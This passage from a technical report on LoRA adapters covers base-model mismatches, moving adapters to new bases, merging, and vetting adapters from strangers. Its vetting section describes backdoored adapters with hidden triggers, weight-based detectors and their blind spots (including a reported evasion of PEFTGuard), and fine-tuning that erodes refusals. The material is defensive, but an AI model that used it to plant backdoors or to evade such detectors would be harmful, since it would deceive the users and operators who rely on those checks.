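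The name check can also reject adapters that fit. Aharon and colleagues compared names against NousResearch/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a copy of Meta's model in another organization's account. Read literally, their rule rejects an adapter whose configuration names Meta's own repository. It also rejects adapters whose configurations name 4-bit copies, like the one vynr1504 used for the chess adapter, even though the weights in those copies are rounded versions of the same numbers. If the survey applied the rule this strictly, some of the 15 Llama adapters it counted as mismatched may have been for the right model.

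Comparing hashes of the base weights, as OpenDelta did, avoids the problem with mirrors. Aharon and colleagues also publish hashes for their two base models. But a hash changes when somebody saves the same weights in a different number of files, and it can't match a quantized copy to its original. A short list of names that refer to the same weights, checked once by hand, would be more practical for most users.

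#### The wrong-base experiment

Aharon and colleagues found that merging four adapters that had passed the audit lowered the model's GSM8K score by 9.2 points, while merging the original, unaudited four lowered it by 21.7 points. They attribute essentially all of the difference to one adapter in the unaudited set whose configuration names Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, as its base model.

However, the two sets differ in more than one adapter. The original set had the wrong-base adapter and the no-op in place of the audited code and medical adapters. Fortunately, the paper also reports what happened when each rejected adapter was added to the audited four:

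| Merged into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% |
| Audited four | 61.5% |
| Audited four and the no-op | 61.2% |
| Audited four and the wrong-base adapter | 38.1% |
| Original four (mathematics, general language, the no-op and the wrong-base adapter) | 49.1% |

Adding the wrong-base adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 23.4 points, so the adapter clearly caused the damage, and the change from 9.2 to 21.7 if anything understates its effect. But this doesn't prove that the mismatch was the reason, because Aharon and colleagues never tested the adapter on Llama 3, where it might lower GSM8K scores too. Its norm is 46, nearly three times that of the largest audited adapter, and its repository name, Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA, gives no sign that its author meant to preserve arithmetic ability.

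Adapters can also do a lot of harm on the correct base. In the same paper, an adapter for controlling smart-home devices passed both checks for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 but lowered its GSM8K score by 13.3 points when used alone. Testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without the suspect adapter would show how much of the loss comes from the mismatch. Until someone runs that test, the 7.2-point loss measured by Chen and colleagues is better evidence of the harm a mismatch does, because their study tested the same adapters on both versions.

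The paper also shows that a mismatch is hard to detect from outputs. On the ten short prompts, the wrong-base adapter changed the next-token probabilities by 0.10 on a standard measure of difference (KL divergence), which is within the audited adapters' range of 0.01 to 0.42. A quick test can therefore catch an adapter that does nothing, but to catch one on the wrong base, the user needs the configuration or a longer test with a known correct score.

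### When the base model disappears

An adapter can outlast the repository that hosts its base model. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its Hugging Face repositories, including `runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5`, which many image adapters and training scripts named as their base model. The adapters still worked for people who already had the base weights. Everyone else got errors until they changed the repository name to that of a copy. A community account hosted one, which the licence allowed.

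Authors who had recorded only the repository's name couldn't use it to check whether a copy was identical to the original. A recorded hash of the weights file would have let them check. A commit hash is less useful after the original repository is removed, because a copy in a new repository has a different history.

Renaming is usually less disruptive, because the Hub redirects the old name to the new one. For example, Meta dropped the "Meta-" prefix from its Llama 3.1 repositories, and configurations that use the old names still load. However, a program that compares names as plain text will treat the old and new names as different models.

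It is more serious when a hosted service retires a base model, because the customer never had the weights. OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and customers who still wanted a fine-tuned model had to fine-tune a replacement. Models that come with an operating system can change even faster. Chen and colleagues count three or more changes to the model on Apple's phones in the year to June 2026.

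*Cross-LoRA* (2025) states that when a base model is replaced or deprecated, its adapters must be retrained or discarded. This is true of a hosted model, but anyone with a copy of an open model can keep using it for as long as they have software and hardware that can run it. A complete archive contains:

- the base model's weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and licence, with hashes
- the adapter's files and card
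- the library versions, preferably as a container image that includes the software itself
- a few prompts with their exact answers and first-token probabilities
- the training data and the test, where the author has the right to keep them

The base weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up 16 GB and a hundred rank-16 adapters take up 17 GB, so keeping the base with a collection that large only about doubles its size. Software may be harder to preserve than weights, since a container from 2024 might not run on a GPU from 2030. The saved answers let somebody check whether newer software gives the same results. With a hosted model, the author can save only the data and the test, which are what they need to train a replacement.

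A base model's licence may let an author keep a private copy but restrict republishing it. Even then, the author can publish the copy's hashes, which help users verify a copy they get elsewhere.

### Moving an adapter to a new base model

The simplest way to get an adapter for a new base model is to train one from scratch on the data used for the old adapter. Another method is worth using only if it saves time, needs less data or works when that data is no longer available.

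#### Starting from the old adapter

If the old and new base models have matching shapes, an author can attach the old adapter to the new model and continue training. Xu and colleagues compared this with training from scratch on six tasks after an update to Llama-3.1-8B. Continued training took 47% less time in total and gave slightly better average accuracy, 89.2% against 88.8%. Their method, ReLoRA, first searches for the best mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model, then keeps the weights close to that mixture early in training. It took 57% less time than training from scratch and reached 89.9% accuracy, so most of the time saved came from reusing the old adapter.

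The paper also reports an 8.9-fold speed-up on one task, based on 255,328 seconds for training from scratch. But it lists only 2,791 minutes (167,460 seconds) for the entire process on the same task, so the overall figures seem safer to rely on.

Dinh and colleagues adjust the old adapter before training continues. They run the same text through both base models and fit a matrix T that converts the new model's activations into approximations of the old model's. They then replace the adapter's matrix A with ATᵀ, which gives the adapter inputs closer to those it was trained on. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and its vision-language version, this raised average accuracy after training from 83.00% to 83.66%. The small gain suggests that further training corrects much of the mismatch even without this adjustment.

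Reusing old weights doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues found that starting from the copied personal adapter was 1.0 point worse than starting from a general adapter trained on the new base. Their result probably differs from Xu and colleagues' because Xu and colleagues compared the old adapter with a random start, while Chen and colleagues had a better alternative for the same task.

#### Learning from the old model's answers

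*Heirloom* covers the case where the user still has the old base model and adapter but no longer has the training labels. The old model, with its adapter attached, produces a probability for each possible label on a set of inputs. A new adapter on the new base model then learns to match these probabilities. This works across different tokenizers and layer structures because only the probabilities pass between the models.

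Across three upgrades to a new model generation, film-tagging adapters made in this way were 0.5, 1.7 and 0.4 points less accurate than retrained ones, but on two of the upgrades they changed fewer answers that had been correct. This is an advantage if users depend on consistent behaviour, although the new adapter also tends to learn the old one's mistakes. The transfer requires the old base model, which is another reason to archive it.

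#### Translating the weights directly

*Cross-LoRA* needs no data or training. It aligns the main directions of the old and new weight matrices and uses the alignment to convert the adapter's update, BA, to the new model's shape. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a related method for image models, where adapters for SDXL can't be attached to the smaller models derived from it.

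Success is usually measured as the share of a trained adapter's accuracy that the transferred adapter reaches, which makes this kind of transfer look better than it is because it includes accuracy the base model already had. *PorTAL* (Geist, 2026) tested a version of *Cross-LoRA* on Qwen3-8B, where the base model averaged 66.7% over 14 tasks and separately trained LoRA adapters averaged 79.5%. The transferred adapters reached about 86% of the trained adapters' accuracy, but the base model with no adapter reaches 84%. The transfer recovered only about 14% of the improvement that the trained adapters made over the base model.

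#### PorTAL: training for portability

Geist's own method, PorTAL, is designed for portability from the beginning. It divides what an adapter normally learns into three parts:

1. A list of 256 numbers for each task, independent of any base model.
2. A shared network that turns this list into two small matrices, Â and B̂, of a standard width.
3. An alignment for each base model, which converts them to that model's dimensions with A = ÂP and B = QB̂, where P and Q are trained matrices.

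Geist trained all three parts together on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. To move to another base model, PorTAL freezes the first two parts and trains only a new alignment, using examples from all the tasks. It can then export an ordinary PEFT adapter for any of those tasks.

The tests cover 14 multiple-choice tasks. The last two rows come from Ramp's *PorTAL refit for Inkling*, which uses a Thinking Machines Lab model, and Ramp's *portal gemma 4 e2b*.

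| New base model | No adapter | PorTAL | Separate LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Inkling | 67.7% | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.3% | 73.6% | 70.8% |

On Gemma-3-4B, PorTAL recovered about 94% of the improvement from separate adapters. On Qwen3-8B, it reached the separate adapters' best accuracy with about 500 examples per task instead of 1,000. Geist estimates that this would also halve the computation.

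These are good results, but PorTAL still needs labelled examples and a training run for every new base model, so it is closer to a lighter form of retraining than to moving a finished file. It can't convert the thousands of ordinary adapters already on the Hub. It also does worse on some tasks than the averages suggest. On Qwen3-8B, it recovered only 42% of the improvement on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 57% on Winogrande. The Inkling result comes from a single run and is somewhat optimistic because the best checkpoint was chosen using the same questions as the final score. PorTAL has not yet been tested on writing, programming or long procedures, where small errors can accumulate.

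A company with dozens of similar tasks and a new base model every few months could save a lot of work with PorTAL. For somebody with one adapter and its training data, retraining is normally the better choice, since building the shared network first would take more work than it saved.

#### Replacing the adapter with instructions

Instead of transferring weights, *From LoRA to Language* (2026) turns what an adapter has learned into a written document that can be put in any model's prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, one document raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 5% to 55% and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 2% to 66%. The adapter was made for Qwen2.5-7B and can't be attached to either model. But in a variant where the document was improved over repeated attempts, versions written without the adapter transferred just as well. An author whose adapter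 mainly teaches a procedure could therefore try writing the procedure down before training anything on the new base.

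## Vetting an adapter from a stranger

An adapter from an unknown author can do harm in three ways. Opening the file may run code on the user's computer. The author may have deliberately built unwanted behaviour into the weights. Or an honest author may have accidentally weakened the base model's safety training. Each problem needs its own tests. A clean malware scan, for example, gives no evidence of how the model will answer.

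### Files that run code

Older PyTorch weight files, including PEFT's `adapter_model.bin`, use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, one instruction can import a Python function and another can call it. A malicious author can therefore make the file run any code while it loads.

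Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this, and its files contain no instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file consists of a text header of at most 100 MB, which describes the matrices, followed by the raw numbers. PEFT saves adapters in this format by default.

Pickle files are still common, though. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, and 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle files. A repository can also hold both formats. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) looked at repositories whose owners had added safetensors files, and 98.7% still had the old PyTorch file. The simplest precaution is to download only the safe file types:

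```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

snapshot_download("author/adapter", revision="ADAPTER_COMMIT",
                  allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json", "*.jinja"])
```

#### What the Hub's scanners examine

The Hub scans every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that doesn't cover pickle exploits, and a separate scanner that lists the functions each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. The Hub also shows scan results from two outside companies. JFrog's scanner checks whether any code it finds in a model file is malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Protect AI's Guardian checks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. All of these scanners check for dangerous files, but none checks the model for bad behaviour. A file with no badge may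 not have been scanned yet, or its scan may have failed.

Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in their sample. The Hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685. The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25% of a set of 706 harmless files.

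Scanners also miss malicious files. In September 2025, the security company Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the Hub's scanners didn't detect it. The company's scanner, Fickling, flags any import that isn't on an approved list, but in Qin and colleagues' tests it flagged nearly every harmless file.

Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges what each imported function is for. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test collection and flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. It did much better than the existing tools, although the team built both the scanner and the collection. For adapters, refusing pickle altogether is easier, since safetensors can store everything in a LoRA adapter.

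#### Code from elsewhere in the repository

An adapter can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-71281*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a problem in LoRA-GA and CorDA, two of PEFT's methods for choosing an adapter's starting values. Both can load an extra file named in the configuration using unrestricted pickle. The security company Corgea points out that PEFT already had a safer loading function, which these two methods bypassed. In early November 2026, OffSeq, which tracks such flaws, listed versions up to 0.19.1 as affected, with no fixed version and no known attacks. The extra files are for setting up training, so a finished adapter that refers to one deserves suspicion.

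Some model repositories also contain Python code, which most software runs only if the user allows it. *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that vLLM versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0 could run such code even when the user had forbidden it. Adapters can expose users to this risk because a loader that fetches whatever base model the adapter's configuration names may download a stranger's model too. Users can avoid this by specifying a trusted base model themselves.

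### Detectors that read the weights

Research has shown that a shared adapter can contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the adapter works normally without the trigger. Several groups have therefore trained detectors that examine the adapter's weights without running the model.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters to study backdoor detection. Their detector computes the product BA for the query and value projections in every layer, stacks the results and passes them to a small neural network, which labels the adapter clean or backdoored. It was right 98% to 100% of the time on the kinds of backdoor included in its training data.

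A stranger's adapter may contain a kind of backdoor that the detector was not trained on. After training on one kind, PEFTGuard's accuracy on the others ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Training on three kinds, with some changes to the method, raised its accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. PEFTGuard also needs a new classifier for each base model with different dimensions, although 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test.

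Later detectors use a short summary of the matrices' singular values instead of the full matrices. Singular values measure how strong the adapter's change is in each independent direction, and a backdoor is expected to concentrate an unusual amount of its change in a few directions. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter with 20 numbers from a single layer. For each of three small base models, its detector correctly sorted 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. However, the test used the same two kinds of trigger as the training, and missing none of 50 backdoored adapters is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

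*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) summarizes every attention head separately and compares all three approaches on unfamiliar backdoors. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Backdoor left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Single-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
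| RIPPLES | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Syntactic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| StyleBkd | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both older detectors. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, while Sun and colleagues had reported an average of 0.96 for it on the same four backdoors, slightly better than Z-PEFT. The single-layer detector used five numbers in the retest instead of 20. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is that it needs less time and storage. It trained in 31 minutes, and its data for 850 adapters took up 164 MiB, compared with about 3.3 TiB for PEFTGuard.

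All these detectors have gaps that matter for public adapters:

- Pitzalis and colleagues had only query and value projections to test on, so their results may not hold for adapters that cover all seven.
- Both Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard failed on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, when their own training had not included it. PEFTGuard ranked essentially every clean AdaLoRA adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.
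- Neither 2026 detector faced an author who was trying to evade it. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later work has found a way to make PEFTGuard ineffective.

Simple statistics don't reliably identify backdoored adapters either. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of an adapter's change alone perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on one small Qwen model. But in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests on three other models, size was among the weakest signals. The perfect result may reflect how that one set of adapters was trained.

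Even a good detector would raise many false alarms on a public hub. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters have a backdoor, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 509 adapters, only nine of them backdoored. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and an adapter that passes still needs all the other checks.

### Testing behaviour before and during use

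A user can also run the adapter on many prompts and look for strange answers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* points out that this can reveal a backdoor only if some of the prompts are close to its unknown trigger. A thousand prompts of 50 tokens each contain at most 50,000 different tokens, less than 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, and a trigger can be a phrase or a topic instead of a single token. Such tests are much better at finding problems that appear in ordinary use.

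Another option is to check each prompt as it arrives. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the output of the adapter's A matrices, because they found that triggers cause large spikes there at a few tokens. Their method works as follows:

1. Run 40 ordinary prompts and choose the 5% of adapted matrices whose spikes vary least.
2. For each new prompt, calculate *s* = *M* log(1 + *M*/*a*) at each chosen matrix, where *M* is the largest activation at any token and *a* is the average over all tokens. The score is high when a spike is both large and confined to a few tokens.
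3. Standardize the scores against those of the ordinary prompts, average them, and reject the new prompt if the result is unusually high.

This method rejected 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger across 75 backdoored adapters for five models, and took about 30 milliseconds per prompt. It also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, although the threshold would reject only about 0.1% if clean scores followed a normal distribution. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 clean requests a day would reject 3,400 of them. An operator might accept that for a valuable, irreplaceable adapter, but training another would be better in most cases. The method also requires the adapter to stay separate from the base model.

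Repairing a suspect adapter is less reliable. Obidov and colleagues found that further training on clean data reduced the hidden behaviour from 97% of triggered prompts to 9% on average. But the training also changed how some models responded to harmful requests without a trigger.

### Honest adapters that weaken refusals

Post-training teaches most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this even when the new data is harmless, because nothing in the data rewards the model for continuing to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They changed all the model's weights, so the figure may differ for an adapter.

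The repair experiment by Obidov and colleagues provides more recent numbers. This table gives the share of harmful requests, without a trigger, that each model answered before and after training on clean data:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.6% | 51.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 4.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 24.7% | 8.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 12.1% | 2.0% |

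The three models that had most reliably refused harmful requests became much worse at it, while the other two improved. The risk from an adapter made in good faith is probably lower than these numbers suggest, because every model started with a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Clean training may have spread that behaviour to ordinary prompts. On Llama-3, the rate after training was the same with and without the trigger. Whether a model got better or worse depended on the model, so a safety test on one base model can't replace a test on another.

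Authors can limit the loss by including refusals in the training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made models substantially safer. Adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

Someone who receives a finished adapter can't change its training data but can adjust its weights. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the weights of a pre-trained model from those of its safety-trained version to estimate which directions matter for safety. Where a layer of the adapter departs too far from these directions, the method projects that layer's update onto them. This needs no data or training, but it requires both versions of the base model and can remove some of what the adapter learned. The adjusted adapter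 is effectively new, so its usefulness and its refusals both need retesting.

### Signatures and bills of materials

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. On the Hub, authors can sign their commits with GPG, a widely used signing program. Hugging Face notes that this guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. A signature is very useful if the user already trusts the author, but a stranger's signature shows only that different versions came from the same stranger.

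A bill of materials lists everything that went into a piece of software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, have fields for AI models and datasets. For an adapter, the list should include the base model and its hash, the training datasets, the software versions, and any earlier adapter from which training started. If a dataset later turns out to contain malicious examples, an operator with 200 adapters can then search the lists for the affected ones. But the adapter's author writes the list. A signature proves who wrote it but not that it is true, and the operator usually can't confirm from the weights that it is complete.

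### An admission procedure

The cheap checks come first, so that most unsuitable adapters never reach a GPU.

1. **Source.** Find out who published the adapter, what else they have published and whether they sign their work. Copy the files at a fixed commit, because the owner can replace them after the review. This can miss a respected author's honest mistake, or a respected account that somebody else has taken over.
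2. **Format.** Accept only safetensors and plain-text files. If the author offers only a `.bin` file, convert it on an isolated machine with PyTorch's weights-only loading, which blocks most functions. A safe format tells the user nothing about what the weights do.
3. **Configuration.** Check the base model, and reject references to custom code or extra files. Read the chat template too, since it can add text to every prompt. The configuration may still be inaccurate, because the author can edit it freely.
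4. **Norm.** Measure the overall size of the adapter's change, and run a weight detector if a suitable one exists for the base model. As Aharon and colleagues acknowledge, an adapter can pass the base and norm checks and still be harmful.
5. **Safety tests.** Run the same harmful requests with the adapter on and off, along with harmless requests that sound risky. Use the system prompt and chat template planned for real use. A rise from 3% to 50% in harmful answers is obvious after a few dozen requests, but detecting a rise from 3% to 6% reliably takes about 750 with each setting. These tests are likely to miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the prompts.
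6. **Isolation.** Start the adapter on a machine with no passwords, private data or internet access. If it is for an agent, give the agent only the tools it needs. Isolation limits the damage from bad code or a bad action, but it doesn't stop a wrong answer from reaching a person who believes it. A backdoor may also stay inactive throughout the trial.
7. **Logging.** Record the hashes of the base model and adapter, the test results, and which adapter answered each request. This lets the operator trace a bad answer and withdraw the adapter, though only after somebody has noticed a problem. Logs of prompts can also contain private information, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

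Approval should apply only to the exact adapter, base model and settings tested. Combinations need their own tests, because research listed by Promptfoo, which makes security-testing software for AI, has found that some adapters undermine a model's safety only when combined. Ten approved adapters make 45 possible pairs, before counting larger groups or different strengths. Few operators could test them all, so it is practical to block every combination by default and allow only those that have passed.

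## Testing adapters and combining them

A published adapter is worth using if it outperforms an improved prompt, a different setting of the base model, and a new LoRA trained on a few dozen of the user's own examples. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* that research on combining adapters has often left out the comparison with a new LoRA. When they included it, most of the apparent benefit of combining public adapters disappeared.

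### Finding candidates

The quickest way to find adapters for a base model is to open its page on the Hub and filter the derivatives by the "adapter" relation. A library filter separates PEFT adapters from those made with the Adapters library, which AdapterHub lists under `adapter-transformers`. Tags help when people training the same kind of adapter use the same one. According to a passage quoted by a Japanese news site in らぼまる's *Pi・Hermes Agent・Codex CLIアダプター、ローカル実行可能* (2026), about 200 training runs were public under the tag `harness-adapter` in December 2026.

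Reading the cards should cut the list to a handful. An adapter trained on a similar task with a similar input format is a good candidate, especially if its author also gives the base model's score on the same test. Download counts are a weak guide, best used to choose between adapters that look equally suitable.

If the cards are too thin, the user can compare weights. The idea is that adapters for similar tasks should change the base model in similar directions. The user first trains a small LoRA on their own examples. Its change to the weights is Δ₁ = sBA, and the cosine similarity to a candidate's change, Δ₂, is

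cos = ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the overall sizes of the two changes. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant that ignores weights the two adapters push in opposite directions. Another variant compares squared entries, so it measures whether the adapters change the same weights, regardless of direction.

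In their preliminary experiments, running every candidate on examples of the target task and keeping the most accurate ones was simpler and worked best. With 958 candidates and 100 examples, this takes 95,800 answers for one task, which is practical for short answers but not for agent tasks that may take an hour each. Comparing weights takes far less compute, but its first step produces a LoRA for the user's task, after which the user may not need the candidates.

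### Four models to compare

Suppose an insurer has 300 labelled claims and has found a promising claims adapter. It sets aside 200 claims for the final test and uses the other 100 for everything else. It then compares four models:

1. The base model alone, with the chat template and system prompt planned for real use.
2. The base model with a better prompt or a different reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model thinks before it answers. The prompt can include several of the 100 claims with their correct labels.
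3. The base model with the published adapter, using the prompt format its author trained with.
4. The base model with a new LoRA trained on the 100 claims.

The second model can show that the adapter mostly adds a format or habit the user could have asked for. The fourth shows whether the adapter adds anything beyond what a model can learn from the insurer's own data.

All four should answer the same 200 claims, because comparing them claim by claim makes small differences easier to detect. If the adapter corrects 24 of the base model's mistakes and introduces 10 new ones, it gets 14 more claims right, a gain of 7 points. The standard error of that gain is about √34 claims, or 2.9 points. With two independent samples of 200 claims, the standard error would be nearly 5 points, and a 7-point gain would be much less convincing.

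Choosing among many candidates also inflates the winner's score. Suppose 50 adapters are no better than the base model, but each one changes whether the answer is right on 20 of the 100 claims, in a random direction. The best of the 50 will then appear about 10 points better than the base model by luck alone, so the final 200 claims have to play no part in the choice. In their merging experiments, Aharon and colleagues likewise used 50 mathematics problems to probe the adapters, 200 others to choose coefficients, and the 1,319 test problems only for the final scores.

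### Harness adapters as a test case

Adapters for agents are harder to test because the result also depends on the harness, which supplies the prompts and tools and controls when the model stops. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Changing only the harness changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Adapter tests therefore have to keep the harness fixed. Trying the base model in a different harness is also worthwhile, since that may save more tokens than any adapter could.

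Hugging Face's harness adapters are a good example because the team published results for several base models and harnesses within a few weeks. Park (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini 하네스 어댑터 6종 공개*, a detailed Korean summary, describes the training loop:

1. The unmodified harness runs a task in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and calls the model as usual.
2. A proxy between the two records the tokens the model produces.
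3. A verifier scores the result, for example by running a program's tests.
4. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task and updates the adapter to favour the better ones.

An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the version that saved the most tokens, successful attempts also earned a bonus for using few tools:

bonus = 0.1 × (1 − *n*/30)

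Here *n* is the number of tool calls, and the bonus is zero for 30 or more calls. A success with 6 calls scores 1.08, and one with 40 calls scores 1.

This reward probably explains much of what follows. Accuracy can improve only through tasks that the model sometimes solves. If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO has nothing to compare. If every attempt succeeds, the attempts differ only in length and tool use, so training can make the model more efficient on that task but no more accurate.

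#### The November result

On 20 November 2026, Hugging Face published adapters that fit Qwen3.8-27B to the harnesses Pi, OpenCode and Hermes Agent. The increase from 39% to 55% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, mentioned at the start of this report, was measured in Pi. The team also used 51 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. According to 林 (2026), in *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成*, the score on these tasks rose from 39.2% to 64.7%, or from 20 solved tasks to 33.

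These are large gains even for such small tests. But Park notes that the team ran the model with its thinking mode off, so the scores show that the adapter helps a model that answers without thinking first. A comparison with the same base model with thinking on would be more useful to anyone who can use the extra tokens.

#### The December follow-up

*Harness Adapters for All, Now!* (Burtenshaw, Younes B and two colleagues, 7 December 2026) describes adapters for Inkling 2 Mini, a Thinking Machines Lab model, in six harnesses. The Pi adapter has rank 32 and covers only the attention matrices. The team trained it for 100 steps on 531 coding tasks and 900 cybersecurity tasks, with eight attempts per task.

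With each of the six adapters, the model used fewer output tokens, with reductions of 14% to 45% on tasks it solved both with and without the adapter, according to Park. The accuracy results were weaker. Four adapters produced statistically significant gains, each on only one or two measures, while the adapters for Oh My Pi and DeepSeek Harness produced no significant gains. With several measures for each of six adapters, one of the significant gains could easily be due to chance.

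The Pi adapter shows how much results depend on the test settings. According to the passage quoted by らぼまる, the model solved 70.8% of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (63) in at least one of three attempts with the adapter, and 56.2% (50) without it. With the adapter, it also used 38% fewer output tokens and 22% fewer tool calls on the same tasks. But the significant gain in accuracy appeared only with a one-hour time limit, and the difference disappeared with four hours.

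The most likely explanation is that the adapter makes the model faster, so it finishes more tasks before the time limit. This helps users who pay by the hour, but it doesn't mean the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Even the token savings may not reduce running time. Li, Wang and colleagues found that an unmerged adapter made generation 24% slower, though they used a different model. With that slowdown, using 38% fewer tokens would still cut generation time by 23%, but using 14% fewer would increase it by about 7%.

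For another model in the same post, Qwen4-35B-A3B, the team trained adapters at the highest reasoning effort and tested them in Pi with a budget of 32,000 output tokens. Park reports that the base model did as well or better without the adapter when its reasoning effort was lowered to "high" or "low". At the highest setting, the model presumably used much of its budget on thinking, and the adapter corrected a problem that lowering the effort also corrects. Testing only at the highest effort would have made the adapter look much more useful than it is. The team released these adapters as an experimental preview.

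Training a new adapter as a baseline also costs more for agents than for simple classification. The December post gives a cost of about $10 for a Pi adapter for LFM3-1.7B, a small model. But Park points out that the recipe uses two GPUs that together cost $10 an hour and that the full training takes about 48 hours, which comes to about $480.

Supervised training on recorded agent sessions is an alternative to reinforcement learning, but its results seem less predictable. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) reports that this training could substantially change the model's behaviour, and that the effect depended heavily on the recordings, the reasoning format and the harness. Each of the paper's scores comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be noise.

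### Ways to combine adapters

Someone who finds two useful adapters for the same base model may want the benefits of both. Stacking and AdapterFusion, described earlier, keep bottleneck adapters separate and combine their outputs. With LoRA, users can also combine the adapters' weight changes, so that the result runs as one model.

Take two adapters that each change a 2 by 2 weight matrix, with the changes given in thousandths:

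| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 (Δ₁) | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Adapter 2 (Δ₂) | 2 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain sum | 8 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TIES, keeping the largest half | 4 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned coefficients 0.9 and −0.2 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

**Plain summing** applies both changes at full strength:

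W′ = W + Δ₁ + Δ₂

In the top left, the adapters agree, and their sum is larger than either author intended. In the top right, they nearly cancel, so little remains of the change each adapter was trained to make. The software has to add the products BA, because adding the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiplying gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which includes the unwanted terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁.

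**Task arithmetic** multiplies the sum by a constant, λ:

W′ = W + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

A smaller λ keeps the model closer to the base and weakens everything the adapters have learned. With two adapters, λ = 0.5 gives their average.

**TIES** tries to resolve the conflicts. It works in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest entries of each adapter and set the others to zero. Keeping half leaves 6 and 4 from adapter 1, and 2 and −5 from adapter 2.
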